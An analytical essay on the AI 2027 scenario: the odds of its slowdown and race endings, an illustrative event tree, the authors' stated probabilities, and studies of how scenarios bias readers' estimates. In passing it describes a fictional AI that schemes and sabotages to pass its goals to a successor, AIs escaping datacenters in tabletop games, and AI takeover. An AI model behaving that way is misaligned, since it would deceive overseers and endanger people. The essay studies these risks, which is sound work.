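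In the statement that Fortune reported, staff and leaders of rival AI companies asked only for an option to buy time. OpenAI went a little further on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text.

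Anthropic answered within four days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to work together. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The two companies might spend a long time on this disagreement, because a limit does little if a company can exceed it without appearing to.

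OpenBrain's leaders never propose anything like this before the fork. In the story, the companies that want to slow down are the ones that are behind. Competitive position could partly explain the real proposals too. The AI Futures Project judged in February that the top American companies were only zero to two months apart, so none of them would give up a large lead by accepting limits that applied to everyone. A company with OpenBrain's lead would have much more to lose. A close race may therefore make agreed limits easier to accept, even if it also makes stopping alone more dangerous for a company.

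In response to their new forecast, Lifland and colleagues on the AI 2027 team called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally across the whole industry and then through an international agreement. They think companies aren't on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers. In the story, OpenBrain's safety team makes a similar argument in September 2027, but the forecasters are making theirs in public and before such an AI exists.

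### What the record can test

The two endings share everything before the committee's vote, so the accuracy of the story's predictions about 2026 affects the credibility of both equally. Even if Gallup found in October 2027 that exactly 20% of Americans named AI as the top problem, that wouldn't help predict how the committee would vote.

Events in 2025 and 2026 are evidence about whether the world will reach a vote like this one. Voters rank AI low among their concerns, which makes an overwhelming backlash in October 2027 somewhat harder to believe. The race between companies is close, so it is less likely that a single committee inside one of them could settle the matter. Faster AI research makes such a vote more likely, because it makes a system like Agent-4 more plausible by the date in the story.

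But no official in 2025 or 2026 had to choose, as the committee did, between continuing to use a dangerous AI and risking a lead over China. The intrusions of 2026 involved less capable models and a different kind of evidence, and the people responsible could fix the tests and continue their work.

Officials' behaviour in smaller disputes might still be evidence of what they would do in a larger one. In February 2026 the administration punished a company for insisting on restrictions, which suggests that the same people might vote to keep Agent-4 running. The president's talk of guardrails with China in November suggests that they might vote against it. But neither decision required them to give up anything like a lead in superintelligence or to believe that an AI was lying to them.

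## What do two endings imply about the chance of each?

Kokotajlo and colleagues set two endings side by side but gave no probability for the vote that separates them. Anyone who wants one first has to decide what to measure, because "the chance of a slowdown" could mean at least four things:

- **The exact path:** the chance that events unfold as they do in the slowdown ending, from the memo to the 6–4 vote.
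- **Any government-imposed slowdown:** the chance that some government slows AI down before superintelligence, by whatever route.
- **A slowdown at the fork:** the chance that the committee votes to slow down, given that it exists and has heard both sides.
- **A good outcome after a slowdown:** the chance that things go well, given that somebody has slowed down.

One person could consistently give the exact path less than a 1% chance and a slowdown at the fork a 50% chance. Two people arguing about whether "the slowdown" is realistic may not disagree if one means the path and the other means the vote.

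### An event tree

An event tree breaks a path into steps and multiplies their probabilities. All the probabilities in this one are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is a forecast.

| Event | Chance, given the events above it | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers detect misalignment in the leading AI | 0.5 | 50% |
| Somebody leaks the evidence | 0.5 | 25% |
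| The government forms a body with the power to stop the AI | 0.4 | 10% |
| That body votes to slow down | 0.5 | 5% |

Each number in the middle column is the chance of an event given that the earlier events have already happened. The 0.4 is the chance that a government creates such a body after a leak has alarmed the public. The chance would be much lower in an ordinary year, and using that figure would make the total far too small.

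In this tree, the body meets in 10% of futures. It votes to slow down in 5% and to carry on in the other 5%, so both endings of AI 2027 fall within that 10%. The other 90% have no vote. Researchers detect nothing in 50% of futures, they detect something but nobody leaks it in 25%, and the leak fails to produce a powerful enough body in 15%. Some of those futures turn out fine, perhaps because the AI was aligned all along, but in most of them work on the AI continues without anyone having to decide that it should.

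Small disagreements about the four probabilities change the result a lot. Raising them all by 0.1 gives about 11% and lowering them all by 0.1 gives about 2%, a more than fivefold difference, even though neither change would seem unreasonable at any single step.

Even 5% is much too high for the exact path, because the tree leaves out nearly all the detail. Suppose the leak had a one in ten chance of coming in October 2027, and about half of all votes to slow down were 6–4. The 5% would then fall to about 0.3%. Including the choice of newspaper and the amended contract would lower it further, although the choice of newspaper matters to very few people who ask about a slowdown.

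### Other routes to a slowdown

Governments could also slow AI down without the committee. Congress could pass a law after a fatal accident, the United States and China could sign a treaty, or a president could take over several companies at once. Suppose each of these three routes has a 10% chance of happening before superintelligence, and that all four routes, including the committee, are independent, meaning that whether one happens doesn't change the chance of the others. The chance that none happens is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%, so the chance of at least one is about 31%.

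The 31% chance of some slowdown is six times the chance of the committee's route. If no such committee would vote to slow down, the total would fall only to 27%. On these numbers, even if Max Harms is right that serious people would dismiss the *New York Times* story, that chance would barely change.

But his reasons for doubting the committee apply to the other routes too. Leaders who learn to ignore ambiguous warnings from a safety team will probably also ignore them when they negotiate a treaty. The same president, voters and fear of China affect every route, so the routes' outcomes are correlated.

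Suppose there is a 25% chance that leaders are receptive to warnings about AI. If they are, the committee's route has a 17% chance of producing a slowdown and each of the others has a 37% chance. If they aren't, every route has a 1% chance. Averaged over both cases, the committee's route has a 5% chance and the others have 10% each, as before. The chance of at least one slowdown is 79% with receptive leaders and 4% without them, which averages to about 23%. That is lower than the earlier 31% because the routes are now more likely to succeed or fail together.

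With the strongest possible correlation, the less likely routes would succeed only in futures where the most likely one did too, and the total would be 10%. One route can also prevent another, which raises the total. A strict law in early 2027, for example, might stop anyone from building Agent-4, leaving a committee nothing to vote on. If at most one of the four routes could succeed, the total would be the sum of their chances, 35%.

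Correlation also makes early events better evidence about later ones. In the example with receptive leaders, if one of the 10% routes happened, the chance of each of the other two would rise from 10% to about 34%, because leaders who had acted once would probably be receptive. If the routes were independent, it would stay at 10%. So a minor AI law in early 2027 could be decent evidence about a later treaty, even if the law did very little.

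Any estimate for this broader class also depends on what counts as a slowdown. The vote in AI 2027 delays superintelligence by about four months compared with the race ending, and the committee that votes includes company leaders. A forecaster who required a delay of at least a year, or a decision by the government alone, wouldn't count that vote. Another who counted every law that holds up a model for a month of testing could easily give an estimate several times higher while expecting the same events.

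### Why a most likely story can still be improbable

Kokotajlo has described AI 2027 as the team's best guess at each moment, but a long series of best guesses can be very unlikely to all be right. Suppose a story has ten steps and the writer has a 70% chance of getting each one right, given that the earlier ones were right. The whole story then has a 2.8% chance of coming true. A rival story that differs only at the last step has at most a 1.2% chance, so the original is more than twice as likely.

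AI 2027 depends on at least one step that its own authors doubted. Agent-4's plotting comes to light in September 2027, but Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a note that it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught it. One reason is that Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at coding and AI research. They also don't know how much effort or expertise a real company would devote to looking for this kind of deception. Finally, they are unsure how much sabotage and lying a misaligned AI would need to pass its goals on to its successor, and an AI that needed very little would leave few traces.

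If nobody catches Agent-4, there is no memo to leak and probably no committee, so the story would reach something like the race ending without a fork. The authors could call a failure to catch Agent-4 "very plausible" and still think detection somewhat more likely than not, but the phrase does mean they saw a substantial chance that the vote would never happen, even before they considered the leak or the government's response.

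Under the heading "Mode ≠ Median" in MIRI's commentary, Harms distinguishes the mode, the single most likely date, from the median, the date with equal chances on either side. Like Lifland, he thinks the story contains too few shocks, and he adds that surprises can delay AI by more than they can speed it up. His median is therefore 2030 or 2031, later than in the most likely single story, where humans lose control around the end of 2027.

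Scott Alexander said much the same in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025). He explained that Kokotajlo still considered 2027 the most likely year for rapid AI-driven progress, but that his median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing. Most of the other members had later medians. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies roughly a one in five chance of AI moving at least that quickly.

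The event tree's 5% assumes that a powerful AI arrives. Multiplying it by a one in five chance of such rapid progress gives a 1% chance of a slowdown by this route on roughly this schedule. Even that may be too high, because faster progress leaves less time for a leak and a new committee.

These low figures don't count against AI 2027, because any equally detailed forecast would have them. They also mean readers can't compare the chances of the two endings by asking which story sounds more likely. In the tree, the committee carries on in 5% of futures and slows down in another 5%. But once other routes to each outcome are included, governments impose some kind of slowdown in about 31% of futures and none in about 69%, mainly because continuing doesn't require a committee, a leak or a decision.

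### What does a 6–4 vote measure?

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to slow down in one and to carry on in the other. The margin can't be the probability of each outcome, because the two probabilities would add up to 120%.

A vote's margin shows how one group voted on one occasion, not how often similar groups would reach the same decision, and the two can be far apart. If each of the ten members independently has a 0.5 chance of favouring a slowdown, at least six of them vote to slow down in 386 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes, or 38%.

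| Chance that each member favours slowing | At least six vote to slow | 5–5 tie | At least six vote to continue | Exactly 6–4 to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 17% | 20% | 63% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 25% | 38% | 21% |
| 0.6 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 25% |

A small change in members' views can cause a much larger change in the committee's chance of choosing a slowdown. When each member's chance of favouring a slowdown drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the committee's chance of reaching six votes falls by more than half. Ties also matter, because about a quarter of votes end 5–5 when each member is equally likely to vote either way. If a tie meant carrying on with current plans, the committee would do so 62% of the time.

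The votes in AI 2027 are fictional, so they aren't observations of how a committee would vote. Even a real 6–4 vote would be weak evidence of the members' underlying views. If each member had a 60% chance of voting to slow down, the committee would produce exactly six votes to slow 25% of the time. If each had a 50% chance, it would do so 21% of the time, so the result would barely help an observer tell the two cases apart.

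Real members wouldn't vote independently either. If all ten voted with the president, and the president had a 40% chance of wanting a slowdown, the committee would choose a slowdown 40% of the time rather than 17%.

The split between company and government seats could matter even more. Suppose that five company leaders always vote to continue, while each of five officials has a 90% chance of voting to slow down. The average member has a 45% chance of voting to slow down, but the committee can never reach the six votes it needs to do so. If a sixth such official replaced a company leader, the chance of a slowdown would rise from zero to 53%, since all six officials would have to agree. AI 2027 leaves out who holds which seat, so readers couldn't estimate the chance of a slowdown even if they knew how worried each group was.

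The committee in AI 2027 could have voted 10–0 to continue in one ending and 10–0 to slow down in the other, and the endings would be just as likely as they are now. The close vote makes the story more interesting and makes both endings feel possible. It may also reflect the writers' own sense that the decision could go either way.

### How often would a slowdown go well?

A vote to slow down only gives researchers more time, which may not be enough to solve alignment. In AI 2027, OpenBrain votes in October and has an aligned AI by January. In *#253*, a July 2026 podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo said that a few months are probably not enough to solve alignment, even with help from expert-level AIs, and that it will probably take more than a year. If he is right, most slowdowns as short as the one in AI 2027 would fail.

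Luisa Rodriguez, who had interviewed him in September 2025, summarised his view of this ending, in which developers pause at the last minute, as a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. Lifland told AXRP that the authors have different exact probabilities for how well the slowdown ending would go, but he gave no figures.

Even if alignment works, the slowdown ending leaves a small committee in control of the AIs. Alexander writes that rule by such a group could fairly be called "technofeudalism". So the chance of a good outcome depends on whether "good" means that humans survive or that ordinary people also keep some say. For illustration, suppose that alignment works after 40% of slowdowns and that power ends up widely shared in half of those cases. Then 40% of slowdowns are good in the first sense and 20% in the second. Since the committee's route accounts for 5% of all futures, its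 good outcomes make up 2% of all futures in the first sense and 1% in the second.

Slowing down can be the better choice even if the slowdown ending is unlikely. A 40% chance of survival is low, but it would still be eight times as high as a 5% chance from racing. People sometimes mistake doubts about the slowdown ending for doubts about the decision to slow down.

The project's tabletop exercises show how a government could slow AI down and still fail. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had run about 100 games. Leaders in these games often let the situation get out of control, then agreed to shut AI down after an alarming event, such as an AI escaping from its datacenter. By then it was usually too late. About four games ended in the same position: an international agreement had closed most datacenters, a rogue AI was hiding on scattered computers, and the United States, China or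 both were running a small secret project. These games ran out of time before it was clear who would win.

Each of those four games would count as a government-imposed slowdown, and none had yet produced a good outcome. Kokotajlo was counting games that reached one specific final position, not every game that included an agreement, so his count doesn't show that slowdowns happen 4% of the time. In about ten of the 100 games, the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had already informally agreed to slow down. Those games went much better on average, though a few still ended in disaster. Because the organisers set the agreement in advance, these games can offer some evidence about what happens after an agreement but none about how likely one is.

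### The odds that the authors have stated

The AI 2027 team has given a fair number of probabilities since April 2025, some as numbers and some only in words. Kokotajlo gave most of the recent ones. He also told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that he didn't expect international regulation to slow the building of a robot economy.

| Date | Statement | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | "Very plausible" that nobody catches the AI's scheming | The AI is like Agent-4 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
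| April 2025 | The story is about as fast as an 80th percentile scenario | None | *Introducing AI 2027* |
| September 2025 | No international regulation expected | AIs are rapidly building robots and factories | 80,000 Hours |
| July 2026 | A major deal with China "seems unlikely", as does making companies go significantly below maximum speed | None | 80,000 Hours |
| July 2026 | 5–20% for Plan A, the slowdown recommended in *AI 2040*, or something like it | None | 80,000 Hours |
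| July 2026 | Roughly 15% for total catastrophe | Governments adopt Plan A | 80,000 Hours |
| July 2026 | "More likely than not" that AIs turn on people | Current conditions | 80,000 Hours |
| July 2026 | 50% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 | None | 80,000 Hours |
| August 2026 | Lifland is below 50% on AI killing all humans; many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story | The AI is misaligned | AXRP |

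AI 2027 doesn't give a probability for the committee's vote, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland gave one in these interviews.

The July 2026 statements put rough limits on the chance of any government-imposed slowdown. Plan A is one kind of slowdown, so the chance must be at least the 5–20% given for Plan A. Kokotajlo thinks it unlikely that anything will make the companies go much slower, which suggests the chance is below 50%. The illustrative 31% falls between these limits, but so would almost any moderate guess.

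The 15% figure is for Plan A, which involves about a decade of internationally monitored development. It doesn't imply that the slowdown ending has an 85% chance of going well, because in that ending OpenBrain spends about three months fixing its AI while a rival catches up.

The statements about takeover don't give the chance of the race ending either. AIs could take over after a vote to continue, after a failed slowdown or without any vote, and Kokotajlo's "more likely than not" covers all of these cases. Lifland doubts that extinction would necessarily follow a takeover, because a powerful AI would need very few resources to keep humans alive. For example, someone who gave a 50% chance to AIs taking over and a 50% chance to extinction if they did would put the chance of extinction from this cause at 25%, even though the race ending finishes with extinction.

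Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Lifland that, as he understood it, the team considered the race ending more likely, and Lifland answered the rest of the question without disputing this. That exchange is the closest thing to a comparison of the endings. The team also wrote the race ending first, as their best guess, which suggests that they considered it more likely. But neither fact is enough to tell how likely they thought the committee was to continue.

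The race ending could be the more likely one even if the committee usually slowed down. Suppose, for illustration, that the committee has a 60% chance of slowing down, humans keep control after 40% of slowdowns, and AIs take over after 80% of votes to continue. Then a vote to continue followed by a takeover has a 32% chance, while a slowdown that leaves humans in control has a 24% chance.

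## How do readers turn the two endings into odds?

Kokotajlo and colleagues gave no probability for the committee's vote, so readers have to supply their own. Few have written one down, and nobody appears to have published a controlled study of people who read AI 2027. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from what reviewers, journalists and commenters wrote about the story and from almost fifty years of experiments on how stories change people's sense of what is likely. The experiments suggest that reading AI 2027 probably makes both endings seem more likely and the futures it leaves out seem less likely. They provide much weaker evidence about which ending gains more.

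### Four ways of reading the story

*Inference* magazine's review describes two of these readings of AI 2027, one as a step-by-step forecast and the other as speculative fiction that tries to convert people to its authors' beliefs about the end of the world. The reviewer recommends both, but finds that the story reads more like a justification worked backwards from runaway AI progress than a sound middle-of-the-road guess. Someone who reads it as fiction doesn't need odds, because a novel's ending only has to fit what came before.

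Manuel, who posted AI 2027 to the Effective Altruism Forum, read it as a cautious forecast. Manuel called it the best-researched report they knew of on a "plausible AGI risk scenario" and suggested sharing it with newcomers and sceptics. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) The word "plausible" is vague enough to cover a 40% chance or a 1% chance.

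Other readers remember AI 2027 as a warning. In July 2026, Semafor introduced *AI 2040* by describing AI 2027 as a "gloomy prediction" that humanity won't survive if AI progress continues unchecked. That is a fair summary of the race ending, but the article never mentions the slowdown ending, so anyone who knows AI 2027 only from the article has one outcome to consider instead of two. The journalist also cited AI 2027 as an example of the AI safety movement using fear to motivate people, and asked Kokotajlo whether optimism might work better. He answered that the goal was careful analysis, not persuasion.

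A fourth group sees the ending as a choice that the public can influence. One commenter accepted the story's premises for the sake of argument and asked what an average person should do about them. The commenter suggested continuing to invest in companies like Nvidia, considering a move to the United States, and publicising AI 2027 so that powerful politicians would push for the slowdown ending. The first two suggestions treat the story as a forecast to profit from, while the third assumes the ending is still undecided. The story gives the third little support, because public pressure is just as immense before the vote to race. Still, someone deciding whether to campaign needs to estimate how much a campaign would change the odds, which is separate from estimating the odds themselves.

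Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, fits none of these groups. In an endorsement on Kokotajlo and colleagues' website, he says that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. His is probably the most sensible way to read the story, though it doesn't give odds for the two endings either.

### What did the disclaimers correct?

The day after publication, *LessDoom* predicted that most people would ignore the disclaimers and see a serious policy endorsement because of the document's format. In one ending, people do what the authors broadly think is right and get abundance and democracy, while in the other they do what the authors think is wrong and everyone dies.

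This is only partly a misreading, since the authors do think slowing down is better than racing. Some readers also noticed the disclaimers. *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, an anonymous online guide, correctly reports that the authors recommend neither ending. But it also claims that each ending comes with "a probability the authors are willing to defend" and that the authors put approximate probabilities on every branch point, and both claims are false. The guide doesn't deserve much weight, because it makes other careless errors. For example, it claims that readers never find out whether Agent-5 acts against humans, although all humans are dead by the end of that branch. Still, the mistake about probabilities is easy to make. Several of the authors are known for forecasting, so readers may assume they have a probability for each ending, and the disclaimers don't state how likely the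 authors think either one is.

On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings" after readers misunderstood the date. In it, they said that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, and that 2027 was their most likely year, not their median. The *Walkthrough* lists this as a claim they have since "walked back", although the note describes what they believed when they published. A reader who confuses the most likely year with the expected year can easily make the same mistake about the race ending, which was the authors' best guess at a single story.

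*LessDoom* expects readers to see a choice, but Saffron Huang, the Anthropic researcher whom the *Inference* reviewer quotes, has almost the opposite worry. She accuses the team of trying to make frightening outcomes seem unavoidable, and thinks this makes them more likely to happen. Both could be right about different readers. But everyone quoted so far cared enough about AI to write about it, and a few reactions from such people can't show how common any of these readings is.

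### A cause can make an event seem more likely

In the best-known experiment on this problem, reported in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. In a separate experiment, 245 students answered similar questions.

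| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Diplomatic break: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and diplomatic break: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in American oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% | 1.6 |
| Students | North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood: 3.1% | 1.4 |

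The figures are geometric means, which are less affected by a few very high answers than ordinary averages are. In every row the longer description got the higher estimate. That can't be right, because any year with an invasion and a diplomatic break is also a year with a diplomatic break. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Each forecaster saw only one version. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody could therefore have taken the shorter version to mean a break without an invasion, which might have excused their answers. The essay also asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

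Readers of AI 2027 are in the same position as the forecasters who read about Poland. They read about the slowdown together with a leak, a backlash and a new committee, without first being asked whether any government will slow AI down. So they may well give the story's exact route a higher chance than they would have given all routes combined. The size of the effect is harder to transfer, because estimates below 1% can triple while rising by less than half a percentage point, but someone who already gives a slowdown a 40% chance can't triple it.

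Adding a motive has a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described Mr P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction, to 171 students and asked them to rank possible police conclusions about him by likelihood. One conclusion was that he had killed an employee, and half the students saw a version that added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Of the students who saw the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than Mr P. being a drug addict, compared with 23% of the others, even though a killing for one motive can't be more likely than a killing for any motive.

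In AI 2027, only the vote to slow down comes with stated motives, such as public pressure, so on this evidence it should seem the more natural of the two votes. The advantage may be small, however. Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a motive makes an event seem more likely when the motive is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not something people would have thought of anyway. Readers who reach the vote have just finished a chapter about public pressure, so they probably already have that motive in mind.

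Tversky and Kahneman also warn that scenarios make an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, seem more likely than an equally probable one that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. The slowdown ending looks a lot like a plan that succeeds. It could go wrong in dozens of ways, each a little far-fetched, and a reader who considers them one at a time could dismiss them all and underestimate the chance that at least one happens.

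### Picturing one ending, and picturing many

Stories may have this effect even if they don't explain what causes the outcome. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

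If picturing an outcome is enough to make it seem likelier, the missing reason for the race vote matters less. Few readers will forget the race ending, in which an AI kills everybody with biological weapons. The bureaucratic bargain in the slowdown ending is harder to picture, even though the slowdown vote is better explained. So Carroll's result suggests that readers will give the race ending higher odds, while the experiment with Mr P. suggests that they will find the slowdown vote more likely.

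I would not lean on either too hard.

In his second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or bad season for a champion college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Each student pictured only one outcome, while someone who reads both endings of AI 2027 pictures two, and the effects might largely cancel out. Readers who stop after one ending are more like Carroll's students, and the PDF edition puts the race ending first.

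The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts for almost twenty years, tested how considering many outcomes affects people's forecasts. He described the experiment in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts first gave probabilities for simple questions, such as whether Canada would break up. They then worked through detailed branches that combined election results, a referendum in Quebec, economic downturns and degrees of bitterness. Their probabilities added up to 1.0 before the exercise, as they should, and to 1.58 on average afterwards.

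The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, reached 2.09. Foxes are normally the better forecasters, but hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, were less affected. In a post for Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan adds that foxes who specialised in the country concerned did worst, and that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that never happened. Tetlock writes that vivid branches make it "increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

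Making the experts adjust their probabilities to add up to one didn't fix the problem. According to Collins, the foxes didn't return to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. Suppose, for example, that a reader begins with a 20% chance of something like the race ending, 10% for something like the slowdown ending and 70% for everything else. Reading the story makes each ending feel twice as likely, and the reader doesn't reconsider the rest. The total is now 130%, and scaling it back to 100% gives about 31%, 15% and 54%. The race ending is still twice as likely as the slowdown ending. But although the reader has learned only that someone could write such a story, the combined chance of the two endings has risen from 30% to 46%.

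The effect is probably smaller on readers of AI 2027 than on Tetlock's experts, who had to assign a probability to every branch. The authors may be more susceptible than readers because, rather like the specialist foxes, they know the subject well and explored many branches.

### Do two endings suggest even odds?

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen reported in 2005 that people who divide probability among listed options tend to spread it too evenly. A list of two endings would then pull readers' estimates towards 50% for each. Someone who would have given a slowdown a 20% chance without a list might say 35% after seeing the two endings, halfway between 20% and 50%.

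The number of endings, which the authors chose, would also affect readers' odds. *LessDoom* called for a third ending, in which America slows down and China wins, as an argument against slowing down. Two of the three endings would then begin with an American slowdown, so if readers split the odds evenly, adding this ending would pull their estimate of a slowdown towards 67% instead of 50%.

Readers could also reach even odds by treating the endings as a sample. *The narrative bias revisited* varied how many individual stories people read but kept the share that reported a given event the same. The number of stories made no difference, which suggests that people judge likelihood by the proportion. One of the two endings in AI 2027 is a catastrophe, but the authors added the second ending to offset the first, so the proportion doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is.

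Readers may also reach the same answer more reasonably, by assuming that busy forecasters wouldn't spend months on an ending they thought had no real chance of happening. That inference would be sound only if the authors had picked both endings by likelihood, and they didn't. Explaining this more prominently would probably help, but perhaps not much, since *The narrative bias revisited* found no evidence that assumptions about why someone is telling a story fully account for the story's influence.

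An even split can be a reasonable starting point when the outcomes cover every possibility. Tetlock's experts barely beat a rule that gave the same probability to each of three outcomes of this kind, such as economic growth below, within or above a certain range. But the two endings of AI 2027 leave out every future in which no committee votes.

Seeing several scenarios can also make people less certain, as Paul Schoemaker found in 1993. For some readers this would be an improvement. Someone sure that governments will never restrain AI could read the slowdown ending and conclude that restraint is at least possible, and someone who trusts governments to step in could become less confident after reading the race ending. But researchers who ask for a single number can't tell these readers from the ones who simply counted the endings, because people who have no idea and people who see two options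 both tend to answer near 50%.

### Would a stated probability have helped?

Printing a probability beside each ending would help some readers more than others. In *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) studied forecasts that contained both a story and a number. According to slides from Decision Research, 58 people, 91% of them graduate students, read three simulated intelligence forecasts of a terrorist attack. Each forecast combined a narrative with a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries and a stated probability of 1%, 5% or 10%.

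People who were good with numbers relied more on the stated probability. Less numerate people relied more on the narrative, and the stated figure hardly changed how likely they thought an attack was. Both groups were highly educated, so many members of the public might pay even less attention to a number. AI 2027 gives no probability for the vote, so even its most numerate readers have only the narrative to judge by.

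The wording of the question may matter as much as the number. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible because everyone in that group is also in the first. When other students estimated how many out of 100 men belonged to each group, 25% made the same mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

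A similar question about AI 2027 would ask readers to imagine 100 futures and estimate how many have a committee like this one, and in how many of those the committee votes to slow down. This would remind readers that most futures might not have a committee, but it wouldn't help them choose the numbers. The health survey also posed a much simpler problem.

Better probabilities might also change behaviour less than one would hope. In *The narrative bias revisited*, stories most affected a measure of perceived risk that didn't use numbers, while answers on probability scales mostly followed the statistics. That non-numerical measure also best predicted what people intended to do, and stories raised it more than they lowered it. A reader could therefore finish both endings, give sensible odds and still feel more endangered, because the happy ending doesn't fully offset the other one. The commenter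 who thought about buying shares and lobbying politicians never mentioned a probability.

### Experiments with material about AI

None of the studies described so far was about AI. In the largest study about AI, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group saw none.

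Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi didn't find consistent evidence that these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, which worried participants more than existential risks throughout.

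A quarter of a point is a small change, but five headlines are also much less to read than AI 2027. The result is most useful for thinking about people who only hear of the story through the press, like Semafor's readers. It is weaker evidence about the odds people assign, because the capability question covered how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" the problem. Someone could become more convinced that AI could destroy humanity without expecting it to.

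Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing a text like AI 2027. He surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each of them one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future, and another was an ordinary magazine article about AI that left out existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their concern rose slightly, but no reading had a statistically significant effect.

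Vivid scenarios may still influence experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so a comparison between two texts could reliably detect only a large difference. The excerpts also took less than five minutes to read. But some of the experts' comments suggest resistance. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to extrapolating from trends.

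Newcomers seem easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. The median estimate after the event was 70%.

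There was no control group, the audience had chosen to come, and people may have wanted to please their hosts. The question is also easy to misremember. Respondents estimated the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continued unimpeded, so their answers left out the chance that somebody would impede it. A person could answer 70% and still think a slowdown likely. Semafor's summary of AI 2027 has the same "if", and readers who forget it will mistake a conditional probability for a prediction.

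The date in the title may alarm people less than the November note might suggest. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, by Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang, reports a March 2024 survey experiment. People who read that job-threatening AI was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than people who read that it was a long way off. But the experiment was about employment, and Americans have seen a lot more of AI since then.

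Personal stories do seem to make risks feel closer. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people work with an AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies on science funding or satellite security. This made the risks feel closer than an expert-written account did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in two experiments with about 1,900 people in total. AI 2027 is more like the expert-written account, since it is set in the White House and in datacenters and the reader isn't in it. A risk could also easily feel closer without seeming more likely.

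*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study of 42 people recruited from a LessWrong group on Telegram, comes closest to testing the fork itself. About half the participants first imagined being the American president, with China days or weeks from handing its military to a rapidly improving AI and every adviser recommending a strike. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the two countries in the next 100 years.

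| Cooperation between the United States and China | Without the crisis story | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI labs and datacenters | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

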